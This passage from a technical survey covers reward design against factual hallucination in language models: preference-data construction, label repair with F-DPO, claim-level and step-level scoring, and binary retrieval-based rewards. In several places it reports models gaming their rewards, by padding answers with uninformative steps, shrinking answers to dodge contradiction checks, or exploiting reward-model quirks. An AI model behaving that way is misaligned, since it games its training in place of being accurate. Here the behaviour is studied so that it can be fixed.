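| Exports rose from $44 billion to $50 billion. What was the percentage change? | They rose by about 14%. | They rose by about 12%. | Prefer the smaller percentage |

The two export questions use the same figures with the correct and wrong answers reversed. The wrong answers divide by the new value instead of the old one, which always makes a fall look larger and a rise look smaller. If 80% of the pairs were about falls, a reward model could get 80% of them right by choosing the smaller percentage, without doing any arithmetic. With equal numbers of rises and falls, this rule would be right only half the time.

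In the pair about the fall, the developer edited the wrong answer to create the chosen one. If every pair were made this way, the reward model could learn to prefer edited text. The pair about the rise also helps prevent this, because the answering model gave the correct figure, 14%, and the developer replaced it with a wrong one to create the rejected answer. Inserted errors are therefore useful even in data built mainly from natural ones.

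The second citation pair trains the reward model to penalise a false title even when the tone is cautious. If the confident answer were preferred in every such pair, the model would learn to reward confidence, which labellers already tend to do. The data should therefore contain about as many pairs in which the confident answer is wrong as pairs in which it is right.

Holding out whole topics for testing prevents the reward model from passing the test by memory. If the developer split the pairs at random, the same invented title could appear in both the training and the test data. For this reason, Chang and colleagues kept all the examples on a topic together, with 37 topics for training and development and 35 for testing. Holding out a whole type of error is a harder test. A reward model trained on wrong bases and miscopied figures, but no unit errors, should still penalise $6 million instead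 of $6 billion if it has learned to check quantities.

Each type of error needs enough test pairs to give a clear result. If a reward model ranks 80 of 100 pairs correctly, its true accuracy is plausibly between 72% and 88%. If it ranks 800 of 1,000 correctly, the range narrows to about 77.5% to 82.5%.

The process has to be repeated because the answering model's mistakes change. Zhang and colleagues tested a GPT-3.5-based detector on four collections of text from successive generations of models. Its F1 fell from 0.780 on the oldest collection (2020) to 0.130 on the newest (late 2023), which included GPT-4's output. The collections also differ in tasks and labels, so newer models' errors may not be the only cause of the drop.

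Errors becoming rarer could account for much of the fall, even if they were no harder to detect. For example, a detector that catches 80% of faulty answers and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones has an F1 for faulty answers of 0.84 when half the answers are faulty. Its F1 drops to 0.14 when only 1 in 100 is faulty, because false alarms then far outnumber real errors. Every preference pair contains one faulty answer, so accuracy on pairs doesn't have this problem, and developers can use it to compare one round of training with the next.

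### Repairing existing preference data

Developers who already have a large set of preference pairs can correct the labels instead of building a new set. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) does this with F-DPO, a version of DPO. F-DPO trains the answering model, but both of its changes to DPO would also work with a reward model's loss.

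The researchers started with about 80,000 pairs of chosen and rejected answers from a public Skywork collection. GPT-4o-mini marked each answer as factual (*h* = 0) or hallucinated (*h* = 1). If the chosen answer was hallucinated and the rejected one factual, a program swapped them. The researchers also had a language model add false claims to correct answers, and balanced the mixture to get 45,000 pairs. They didn't measure the effects of the natural and inserted errors separately.

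The other change makes the model learn more from pairs that differ in factuality. With $\rho_c$ and $\rho_r$ again standing for each answer's new probability divided by its starting probability, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log \rho_c - \log \rho_r - \lambda\,(h_r - h_c))\big).$$

After the swaps, $h_r - h_c$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is hallucinated and 0 otherwise. When it is 0, the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO.

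The main experiments used a very large λ of 100. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has brought the ordinary DPO margin, β(log $\rho_c$ − log $\rho_r$), to 5. In ordinary DPO, the push on the pair would have faded to 0.007. F-DPO subtracts 10 from the margin, so the push is still 0.99. Training therefore keeps pulling the two answers apart long after the pair would have had little effect in ordinary DPO. F-DPO applies the same penalty to a slightly wrong date as to a dangerous medical error.

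GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 10. The table gives the share of answers that scored below 5, which the researchers call the hallucination rate, for four of the seven models:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

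F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on all seven models, but Gemma 2 2B was still worse than before training. Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate in five of the seven models, which fits the argument that standard preference labels can reward false answers.

GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the results, so the gain may come partly from learning what GPT-4o-mini accepts, although its grades correlated well with human judgements on a sample (0.8). TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to attract common misconceptions, gives more independent evidence because its answers are fixed. Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on it rose from 50.0% to 58.5% with F-DPO and fell to 47.2% with ordinary DPO. The F-DPO improvement is proportionally smaller than the fall from 7.2% to 0.8%.

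Swapping labels and adding the penalty both reduced hallucinations. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary DPO gave a hallucination rate of 30.2%. Swapping alone lowered it to 28.0%, the penalty alone to 15.0%, and both together to 8.4%. The formula may explain why the penalty works even when the wrong labels are still in the data. If the chosen answer is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, $h_r - h_c$ is −1, so the penalty becomes a bonus of 100. The loss is then almost zero, and the mislabelled pair has almost no effect on training.

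Swapping is riskier when the labeller makes mistakes. Suppose that out of 1,000 pairs, 800 have two true answers, 100 have a false answer wrongly marked as better, and 100 have a false answer correctly marked as worse. If the labeller judges each answer correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it will correctly swap 81 of the mislabelled pairs. It will also wrongly swap 72 of the pairs with two true answers, because it judges the chosen answer false. Nearly half the swaps would be mistakes, and all of those would get the large penalty. Developers can avoid most of this damage by having a second checker confirm each proposed swap.

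### Hard examples from stronger models

Erfanian and colleagues studied how to train weaker models using errors that strong models make on purpose. They worked on autocomplete for programmers, in which a small model fills a gap in a file, often with a function, setting or software package that doesn't exist. The original programmer's code serves as the correct answer. Three OpenAI models wrote about 2.5 million plausible wrong versions, and the researchers selected about 100,000 pairs of correct and wrong code.

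In the main result, training on 100,000 correct examples raised a 7-billion-parameter model's share of exactly correct completions from 42.9% to 61.7% on a test of invented code. The training used only the correct side of each pair, so the model never saw the wrong code, and the result doesn't show whether training on constructed errors helps.

The researchers also tried two methods that train on both the correct and the wrong answers. ORPO, which combines ordinary training on the correct answer with a preference for it over the wrong one, reached 62.4%, almost the same as training without the errors. DPO fell to 24.2%. Many of its completions continued past the end of the gap, and the researchers suspect that DPO rewarded almost anything that differed from the rejected code. A reward model also needs rejected answers, so it could similarly learn to reward differences from them that don't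 make an answer correct.

The researchers also tested whether training works better with errors that are harder to spot. Three other language models judged each wrong version without knowing that it was wrong, and the researchers grouped the pairs by how many judges it fooled. When trained on 5,000 examples from a single group, the model scored 32.7% with the easiest group, 37.4% with the middle group and 37.7% with the hardest. All three scores are below the 42.9% it achieved with no training, so the comparison is more informative about small training sets than about the best way to use a large one. Again, the model saw only the correct code, so the researchers used the judges' mistakes to select difficult gaps.

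Learning about one type of error helped with others in most cases. Training only on examples chosen for invented functions, only for invented settings or only for undefined variables each gave about 57% overall. Training only on package names gave 25.5%, perhaps because those lines are short and look alike. A developer should therefore test whether training on one type of factual error helps with another. For example, learning to reject invented citations may not teach a reward model to reject wrong percentages.

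Code also has an advantage over most factual questions, because the programmer's original line serves as a reference answer. The researchers acknowledge that their four error types leave out many natural errors, such as off-by-one counts.

### Errors that users report

Users supply real errors when they report wrong answers. OpenAI builds tests from conversations that users have flagged for factual mistakes. In May 2026, it reported that GPT-5.5 Instant made 37.3% fewer inaccurate claims on such conversations than GPT-5.3 Instant, and 52.5% fewer hallucinated claims on difficult questions about medicine, law and finance.

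OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) gives newer figures for the models that replaced GPT-5.5 Instant that August. A language model with web access checked the answers and counted false claims. GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger model, had error rates roughly 60% lower than GPT-5.5 Instant's on flagged conversations, high-stakes questions and more general factual questions. The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna cut them by over 60% on the high-stakes questions and by about 30% on the other two sets. OpenAI cautions that the tests contain unusually difficult cases, so they don't show how often ChatGPT makes mistakes in everyday use.

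A test made of old models' failures can also make a new model look more accurate than it is. For example, suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, their errors are unrelated, and each always gives the same answer to the same question. On a test containing only questions the first model got wrong, the first will fail every question and the second will fail about 10%. The second will appear to make a tenth as many errors, although the two are equally accurate. The effect is smaller if the flagged conversations come from many older models. GPT-5.6 Sol's similar gain on the general factual questions suggests that its improvement is mostly real.

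OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) measures both whether the new model makes any factual error in a flagged conversation and whether it repeats the error that the user reported. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer errors overall than GPT-5.5 but repeated the reported ones significantly less often. Avoiding known mistakes is evidently easier than avoiding mistakes in general. A developer who trains on flagged errors should measure both, or a model that has only memorised some corrections will seem to have become more accurate.

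OpenAI describes using the flagged conversations only for testing. Both documents list information from users among the training data, but neither mentions training a reward model on the flagged errors. Developers who want to use the conversations for both training and testing have to split them first and keep similar questions in the same set. If 50 people flag the same wrong tax allowance, all 50 reports should go into the same set.

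A user's flag doesn't prove that an answer is wrong. The user may be mistaken, or may have flagged a correct answer because they disliked it. Someone has to confirm and correct the mistake before using it for training, as with any other natural error. A mistaken flag does less harm in testing, because the developer can ask the model the question again and check the new answer from scratch.

Errors that nobody flags are the larger problem. People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they tend to notice only errors that look odd. The Reddit user who caught GPT-5's error about Poland's GDP might well have accepted a figure that was wrong by 10%. Invented citation details probably go unreported too, since even the scientists in Martin-Boyle and colleagues' study rarely noticed them. Users are also unlikely to question an error that confirms what they already believe,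 or one whose consequences appear only months later, such as a wrong tax rule.

Differences in how often users report each kind of error can skew the training data. Suppose a chatbot makes 1,000 absurd errors and 1,000 plausible ones, and users flag 20% of the absurd ones and 2% of the plausible ones. The developer receives 200 reports of absurd errors and 20 of plausible ones, so absurd errors make up about 91% of the data. A reward model trained on these reports would be trained mostly on mistakes that people can already catch without help.

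Developers can correct for this by checking a random sample of answers that nobody flagged. If half the errors in that sample are plausible, about half the training pairs should contain plausible errors. Developers can make up any shortage with natural errors from the sample and inserted errors modelled on them.

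## Scoring whole answers, single claims or reasoning steps

A preference pair compares two whole answers, but a factual error often sits in a single phrase. Suppose a user asks for an overview of a country's economy and gets an answer with 20 claims. Nineteen are true, and one says that exports fell by 21% when they fell by 12%. What training can learn from this error depends on what the score applies to:

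| What gets the score | Result for this answer | Information about the error |
|---|---|---|
| Whole answer, compared with another | Better or worse | None |
| Share of claims that are true (factual precision) | 0.95 | A small part of the answer is wrong |
| Whole answer, all or nothing | 0 | Something is wrong |
| Each claim | 1 for nineteen claims, 0 for the export claim | "21%" is wrong |

A preference label can hide the error completely, because a labeller may well prefer this answer to a badly written one.

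### Splitting an answer into claims

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) made factual precision a common measure. The researchers had chatbots write biographies, then split each one into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information. A language model proposed the list, annotators corrected it, and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. An answer's factual precision is the share of its facts that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT, then a few months old, scored 58.3%.

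Whole sentences would have been too coarse a unit to score, because ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 facts on average and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. Facts near the end of a biography were also less accurate than those near the start.

Human checking cost $4 per biography, so the researchers also automated it. One of their checkers, built on a small Llama model, estimated the average scores of two of the three chatbots more accurately than a checker built on ChatGPT, although the ChatGPT checker was better at judging individual facts. The small model accepted some false claims and rejected some true ones, and these mistakes partly cancelled out in the average. That is fine for ranking chatbots, but a reward model needs the individual verdicts to be right, because training would reward the false claims it accepted and penalise the true ones it rejected.

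Biographies consist almost entirely of checkable facts, but other answers also contain advice, opinions and comparisons. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) therefore extracts only claims that can be verified. Its extractor reads one sentence at a time, with a few neighbouring sentences for context, and replaces pronouns with names so that each claim makes sense alone. A program then searches Google for each claim, and a language model decides whether the top results support it.

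VeriScore also rewards completeness. Let *K* be the median number of claims in answers of that type. Then

$$P = \frac{S}{T}, \qquad R = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

With *K* = 20, the economy answer scores 0.95. An answer with only five claims, all true, has perfect precision but scores 0.4.

The same answer can get different scores depending on how a program splits it into claims. An older method called SAFE extracted four overlapping claims from one sentence about Longwood House: that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. If Longwood House were not a museum, three of the four would be false. With nineteen true claims from the rest of the answer, the score would be 20 out of 23, or 0.87. An extractor that kept the sentence as one claim would give 19 out of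 20, or 0.95. Splitting the true claims more finely raises the score. If each of the nineteen became two and the false sentence stayed as one claim, the score would be 38 out of 39, or 0.97. Developers should therefore merge overlapping claims and compare only scores from the same extractor.

Splitting an answer into single claims can also lose a causal link that needs checking. One answer in Song and colleagues' data claimed that a 1968 karate title had "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation. A checker can confirm the title and the reputation separately without confirming that one led to the other. "Exports fell by 12% because of the new tariff" has the same problem.

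Three annotators compared 320 claims with search results and found that the results supported 55%, contradicted 3% and left 42% unsettled. VeriScore treats unsettled and contradicted claims alike, so fifteen out of every sixteen claims it would have penalised in this sample were unsettled, and some of those were probably true.

Checking every claim is also slow. According to *VeriFastScore* (2025), a typical answer of 14 sentences yields 23 claims, and checking it takes about 60 calls to language models and Google and around 100 seconds. At that rate, scoring both answers in 80,000 preference pairs one at a time would take about six months.

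### Serious and trivial errors

Factual precision gives every claim the same weight. Suppose two answers about a medicine each make 20 claims and get one wrong. The first gives the dose as 50 mg instead of 5 mg, and the second gets the discoverer's middle initial wrong. Both score 0.95, although the first error could kill someone. *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (2025) gives a less serious example, in which an answer that gives the number of planets as nine scores the same as one that gets the number right but swaps Earth and Venus.

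The obvious fix is to weight each claim. If $w_i$ is the weight of claim *i*, and $s_i$ is 1 when the claim is true and 0 when it is false, the score becomes

$$\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

If the dose has a weight of 10, the initial 0.1 and each of the other 18 claims 1, the answer with the wrong dose scores 0.64 and the answer with the wrong initial scores 0.996.

Deciding where the weights should come from is harder. *MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer the same question and gives more weight to claims that more of them mention. This identifies the central facts, but not necessarily the ones that are dangerous to get wrong. Every model might mention the year a drug was approved, while only one mentions a rare but fatal interaction.

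*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm. It uses language models to rate each answer from 0 to 4, in half steps, by how badly it would mislead a reader. A score of 0.5 means a careful reader would not be misled, and 2.5 means someone acting on the answer clearly would be. The wrong dose would score 2.5 or above, and the wrong initial usually 0.5. But the initial is the most important part of the answer if the user is trying to tell apart two chemists with the same name, so a rater also has to see the question.

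A score also needs a rule for adding up errors. *ParseBench-2* (2026), a test for programs that convert documents into text, deducts 10 points out of 100 for each wrong number and at most 15 for all minor errors together, so a page full of minor errors can't lose as much as a page with two wrong numbers. The test also deducts less for later errors on long pages. A short page with five wrong numbers loses 50 points, but a page four times as long loses only 23 for the same five errors. That reduction would be a mistake in a reward for medical answers, because five wrong doses are no safer in a long answer than in a short one.

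*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (2026) sorts required facts into three tiers of importance and deducts more for contradicting a fact than for omitting it. Suppose a tier has four required facts, a contradiction counts as −2, and an answer gets three of the facts right. The answer scores 0.75 if it omits the fourth fact and 0.2 if it contradicts it.

Researchers designed all these scales for testing models, and it isn't clear how well they would work in training. If all errors have equal weight, the reward model doesn't have to learn judgements of severity, on which people may disagree. But a wrong dose is so much more serious than a wrong initial that even a crude two-level scale would probably be better than none.

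### Marking the faulty sentence

*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reports the classic experiment on scoring parts of an answer. Annotators read answers to ambiguous questions alongside passages containing the relevant facts. They marked irrelevant or repetitive text within sentences, false or unsupported facts sentence by sentence, and missing information for the answer as a whole. The researchers trained a separate reward model for each kind of fault. During reinforcement learning, the factuality model gave each sentence a reward of +1 or −1 at the sentence's last token.

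For comparison, the same annotators ranked whole answers, and the researchers trained an ordinary reward model on the rankings. Ranking and detailed feedback each took about six minutes per question. The factuality model found no error in 74.9% of sentences before reinforcement learning, 78.1% after training on rankings and 81.6% after training on detailed feedback. This comparison is unfair because the factuality model supplied part of the reward in the last case, but human checks put the three systems in the same order. Overall, annotators preferred the model trained on detailed feedback in 30.5% of cases and the one trained on rankings in 24.5%, and called the rest a tie.

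The gain was modest, and the answering model, T5-large, is very small by today's standards. The reward models' accuracy is more informative. The factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, while the ordinary reward model picked the better answer in 57.2% of pairs. These are different tasks, but the second figure is not far above the 50% expected by chance. The ordinary reward model evidently learned little from rankings of long answers with several faults.

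The three rewards also limited each other's side effects. When the researchers removed the relevance reward, average length rose from 102 to 179 words because the model copied large parts of the passages. Any reward that adds up points for correct sentences or claims encourages such padding. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) counters it by subtracting a fixed penalty for every claim. With a penalty of 0.3, the economy answer would score 19 − 20 × 0.3 = 13 points, and adding a claim would raise the expected score only if the claim had more than a 30% chance of being true.

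Many current systems still spread one score over the whole answer. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, the answering model writes several answers to each question. The algorithm turns each answer's reward $r_i$ into an advantage,

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)},$$

and makes every token in the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose four answers have factual precision of 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.5. The second is the economy answer, and its advantage is +0.89. Training therefore makes "21%" more likely, along with the nineteen true claims.

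*Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) and *FARCA* (2026) both try to direct the penalty at the words responsible for an error. *FARCA* matches each checked fact to the words that express it and can reverse the advantage for those words alone, so "21%" would become less likely while the rest of the answer became more likely. Because a mistaken verdict from the checker would also target specific words, *FARCA* estimates how far to trust each verdict by removing the most relevant sentence of evidence and measuring how much the verdict changes.

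Scoring smaller units doesn't guarantee a more accurate model. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five factuality methods, including FactAlign, which labels individual sentences. FactAlign's published model beat its starting model by 2.7 points on a score that combines precision and completeness. When the researchers trained their own version, without some of the original data, it scored 2.6 points below its baseline.

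### Scoring the steps of a calculation

In mathematics, the natural unit to score is one step of the working. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected 800,000 human labels on steps in 75,000 solutions for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. Labellers marked each step as correct, incorrect or ambiguous. The researchers showed them wrong solutions that the current reward model had rated highly, because the model could learn the most from them.

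The reward model learned to judge the steps in a solution only up to the first mistake. A solution's score was the product of the probabilities that each step was correct. If nineteen steps have a probability of 0.99 and one has 0.1, the product is 0.08, whereas the average is 0.95. One bad step therefore lowers the whole score sharply, as in an all-or-nothing system, but the reward model still shows which step it was.

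When this reward model chose among many attempts at each problem, it picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 competition problems. On newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were correct and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The two reward models had different training data, but step labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that used the same solutions for both. The study tested only this kind of selection, called best-of-*n*. It did not test training an answering model against step scores.

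Steps suit arithmetic because a checker can judge each one from the question and the lines before it. Take a wrong solution to the exports question:

1. 50 − 44 = 6
2. 6 ÷ 44 = 0.136
3. Exports fell by 13.6%

The error is in step 2, which divides by the new value. Step 3 correctly converts the wrong result into a percentage, so penalising it would teach the model to give valid conversions low scores. Step labels can also reveal when a solution reaches the right answer only because two mistakes cancel out.

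Claims in a factual answer usually don't depend on each other the way reasoning steps do. An error in the third claim about a country's economy doesn't affect the fourth, so labels that stop at the first error would miss any later ones. Checking a claim such as "exports were $60 billion" also requires outside evidence, because it doesn't follow from the previous sentence. Multiplying the claims' probabilities to score the whole answer penalises longer answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true, an answer with five claims scores 0.77 and one with twenty scores 0.36.

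Step-level reward models have limits even in mathematics. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports that they typically fail on problems harder than those in the standard collections. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that answering models can learn to exploit the reward models' quirks. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes it as an open question whether step-level reward models carry over to fields such as medicine and law.

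### When only the final answer counts

Reasoning models write out their thinking before they answer, and developers often reward them only for a correct final answer. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, argue that rewarding them this way makes them hallucinate more. They compared six ordinary models with six reasoning models on three tests. On TruthfulQA, for example, DeepSeek-V3 gave truthful answers 53.0% of the time, compared with 45.2% for its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1. They also read 200 cases in which only R1 was wrong, and traced most of them to false steps in its reasoning.

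Rewarding only final answers may well increase hallucination in some models, but the comparison doesn't show that it generally does. Four of the six reasoning models had learned by imitating R1's text, not through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 did better than GPT-4o on all three tests. In one test, models had to say which of two answers was correct. Guessing would give 50%, but one reasoning model scored 11.6%, probably because it often failed to give a usable verdict.

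Li and Ng also offer three theoretical reasons:

- **Unstable updates.** If only 1 attempt in 100 is correct, 99 teach the model nothing and one causes a jump. The typical fluctuation in the update is then about ten times its average size.
- **Forced exploration.** The model has to keep trying unlikely answers to find the correct one, and many unlikely answers are false.
- **Dead ends.** A model that always gives the same wrong answer always scores 0, so nothing pushes it to change.

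The first and third reasons explain why a model might fail to improve, but only the second suggests why it might become less truthful.

FSPO scores the reasoning as well as the final answer. A checker compares each sentence of the reasoning with supplied evidence and gives it 1 if the evidence supports it, −1 if the evidence contradicts it and 0 otherwise. FSPO adds the average of these scores to the reward for the final answer. It then reverses the sign of a sentence's advantage if the sentence's score has the opposite sign. For example, if a correct answer has an advantage of +0.8, a sentence in its reasoning that the evidence contradicts gets −0.8.

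Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 8,000 maths problems and 2,000 questions with Wikipedia evidence. Its rate of truthful answers on TruthfulQA rose from 38.2% to 58.4%, and its accuracy on a set of 500 maths problems rose from 35.7% to 75.5%. Ordinary reinforcement learning probably accounts for much of the gain in maths, but a run that rewarded only final answers did worse on both maths and a hallucination test.

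In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied models with 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters that answered questions about a supplied text. On news articles, 67% of one model's answers agreed with the text, but only 6% of its chains of reasoning had no unfaithful sentences. Counting only the steps that mattered for the answer, the share was still just 39%. Rewarding models only for correct answers made their answers more faithful but their reasoning less faithful.

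FaithRL checks the reasoning sentence by sentence. The program cuts the text at the first unfaithful sentence, and the model continues again from the faithful part. The two versions share a beginning, so the difference in their rewards is attributed to the text after the cut. If the final answer is right, each faithful sentence gets 1 and each unfaithful one gets −1. If the answer is wrong, all the reasoning gets −1.

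The sentence rewards created a new problem. Models learned to write steps that were correct but added nothing, because each one earned a point. Nie and colleagues' program therefore looks for the most similar earlier sentence. If the two are nearly identical in meaning, it deducts 0.2 for the first repetition, 0.4 for the second and so on, until the fifth earns nothing. Another penalty targets repeated phrases. The results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model, averaged over five sets of questions, were:

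| Training | Answers faithful to the text | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.2% | 44.9 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 77.3% | 38.7 |
| FSPO | 69.5% | 54.2 |
| FaithRL | 79.8% | 62.3 |
| FaithRL without the penalty for uninformative steps | 77.9% | 61.1 |
| FaithRL without cutting and continuing | 67.2% | 54.3 |

Cutting and continuing contributed far more than the penalty for uninformative steps. Oddly, rewarding correct answers made the model less accurate, which may mean that the researchers hadn't tuned that run well. The gains were also smaller for a better starting model, Qwen3-1.7B, which was already faithful 90.1% of the time and reached 91.5% with FaithRL. Both step-wise methods check reasoning against a supplied text, so their results are better evidence about summaries and document search than about facts a model recalls from memory.

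### A yes-or-no score for the whole answer

Binary retrieval-augmented reward gives the whole answer one score instead of marking single steps. Chen and colleagues score an answer 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between it and retrieved documents, and 0 if it finds any. "I don't know" also earns 1, because it doesn't contradict the documents.

The training questions came from real conversations with chatbots and called for factual answers. Up to ten web pages were saved in advance for each question, and questions with fewer than three pages were dropped. During training, a search program picks the eight most relevant passages, and Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized language model, compares them with the whole answer in one pass. This method is two to four times as fast as VeriScore because it doesn't extract claims.

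Training uses the usual objective, in which β sets the penalty for drifting from the starting model. With a yes-or-no reward, the factor $e^{r/\beta}$ in the exact solution is the same for all answers that pass, so if a detailed answer was three times as likely as a dull one before training and both pass, it is still three times as likely afterwards. Training therefore makes answers with detected errors less likely without changing the relative probabilities of the rest.

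The researchers compared this reward on Qwen3-8B with DPO on answers of similar length and with reinforcement learning that used VeriScore as the reward, both described earlier. They also trained the model to imitate the most accurate of eight answers and ran reinforcement learning with a language model's quality rating as the reward.

| Training | False claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
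|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| Imitation | 60.9% | 60.2% | 55.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Quality rating | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Yes-or-no reward | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

For long answers, the yes-or-no reward beat VeriScore by only three points, but it caused almost no loss in general quality. The model mostly cut false claims from its biographies, which shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6 on average, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6.

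In short answers, the trained model mostly replaced errors with "I don't know". On PopQA, a set of questions about lesser-known people and things, it declined to answer 55% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22% to 40%. When the researchers told it to guess, it did as well as before training, so training hadn't erased the facts.

Chen and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no score is harder to exploit because it gives no partial credit. Adding another true claim to the economy answer, even an irrelevant one, raises its factual precision from 0.950 to 0.952. The yes-or-no score stays at 0 until the model corrects or removes "21%". They also tested three variants: VeriScore with a pass mark of 0.5, the share of claims that no document contradicted, and a rating from 0 to 10 by the same checker. All three lowered general quality. A pass mark alone wasn't enough,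 so the advantage seems to come from judging the whole answer and allowing no errors.

The score can still be exploited. When β was too low, the model learned to write very short answers, which rarely contradict anything. Tripling β prevented this. False claims also pass if the documents don't mention them. In Song and colleagues' sample, the search results contradicted very few claims.

A more basic objection is that an answer with one error gets the same score as an answer with twenty. Suppose the checker catches every error in the earlier four answers, whose factual precision was 1, 0.95, 0.5 and 0.5. Their rewards are now 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the economy answer gets an advantage of −0.58, the same as the answers that are half false. Training makes the false "21%" less likely, but it also makes the answer's nineteen true claims less likely, and it doesn't favour answers with one error over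 answers with ten.

The difference matters less when the other answers are good. If the other three were perfect, the economy answer would have an advantage of −1.73 whether its reward was 0.95 or 0, because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards.

When most answers contain errors, a strict score may teach the model nothing. If each of 20 claims has an 80% chance of being true, only about 1 answer in 90 is free of errors. A group of eight answers would then usually contain none, so every reward would be 0 and the model would have no differences to learn from. A developer could soften the rule by giving 0 only for serious errors, such as a wrong dose, and deducting a little for minor ones, such as a wrong initial in a name.

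A later comparison found no clear advantage for the yes-or-no score. Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, tested both rewards as baselines for their own method, using the VeriScore measure that combines precision and completeness:

| Model | Before training | VeriScore reward | Yes-or-no reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60.6 | 59.9 | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.6 | 65.2 | 65.8 |
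| Qwen3-14B | 67.5 | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.5 | 68.0 | 68.1 |

The different measure can't fully explain why Qwen3-8B gained almost nothing here. If the model had kept its correct claims and dropped false ones, as in Chen and colleagues' biographies, its precision would have risen, and so would its combined score. Luo and colleagues had a reason to tune their own method more carefully than the baselines, but that applies to both rewards. In their tests, the choice of answering model made a much larger difference than whether the reward gave partial credit.

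## How a reward model can check a fact or a number

Scoring a whole answer, a claim or a single step requires a way to determine what is true. A reward model that works only from memory may be unable to do so, because it may have learned the same falsehoods as the answering model from similar training text and may lack the same facts. Without outside evidence, it can't catch errors that the two models share.

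*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) gives good evidence that language models share many errors. It compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against the 33% expected by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even if different companies had made them. When the researchers used one model's answers to grade the others, weaker models scored too high because shared errors counted as correct.

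Adding a second judge may help less than it seems. If two judges each miss 20% of errors independently, only 4% get past both, but if they miss the same errors, 20% still do. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and specialised grading models from different vendors.

A reward model may still catch some errors. In Kim and colleagues' data, two models that were both wrong disagreed 40% of the time. One model is also often right where another is wrong.

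### Checking without outside evidence

Recognising a fact can be easier than recalling it. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as which made-up medicine cures a made-up disease. The models consistently learned to tell the right answer from a wrong one before they could produce the right answer. When the researchers then trained the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers declined faster than their ability to recognise them. A reward model can therefore sometimes check a fact that the answering model can't recall.

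After training on a new version of a fact, however, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one as correct too. A reward model with this fault would accept both £7,500 and £11,180 as the current threshold for declaring political donations in Britain.

An older study, *Mind the Gap* (2024), found almost no advantage from checking. Qwen2 models with up to 72 billion parameters answered 3,610 trivia questions and then filtered their own answers, which raised accuracy by less than one percentage point. The wrong answers in this trivia test were the models' own guesses, which they already rated as likely, whereas Davidson and colleagues supplied the wrong answers. Using a reward model built from a close relative of the answering model is more like the trivia test. In other tests in *Mind the Gap*, checking helped more when the checker was more capable than the model that wrote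 the answers.

Repeated sampling can also reveal errors, though it is good at finding guesses and poor at finding falsehoods the model has learned. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had small open models answer each trivia question 30 times. On some questions a model gave more than ten different answers, on others it alternated between a right and a wrong answer, and on others it gave the same wrong answer at least half the time. Suppose exports fell by 12%. If 16 of 30 answers give 12% and 14 give 21%, the split shows that the model is uncertain. If all 30 give 21%, sampling can't distinguish the error from a well-known fact.

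### Sources of evidence

Outside evidence is the best answer to the argument about shared gaps, because it can contain a fact that neither model has learned. Each source has its own way of failing:

| Source | How it can check "Exports fell by 12%" | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
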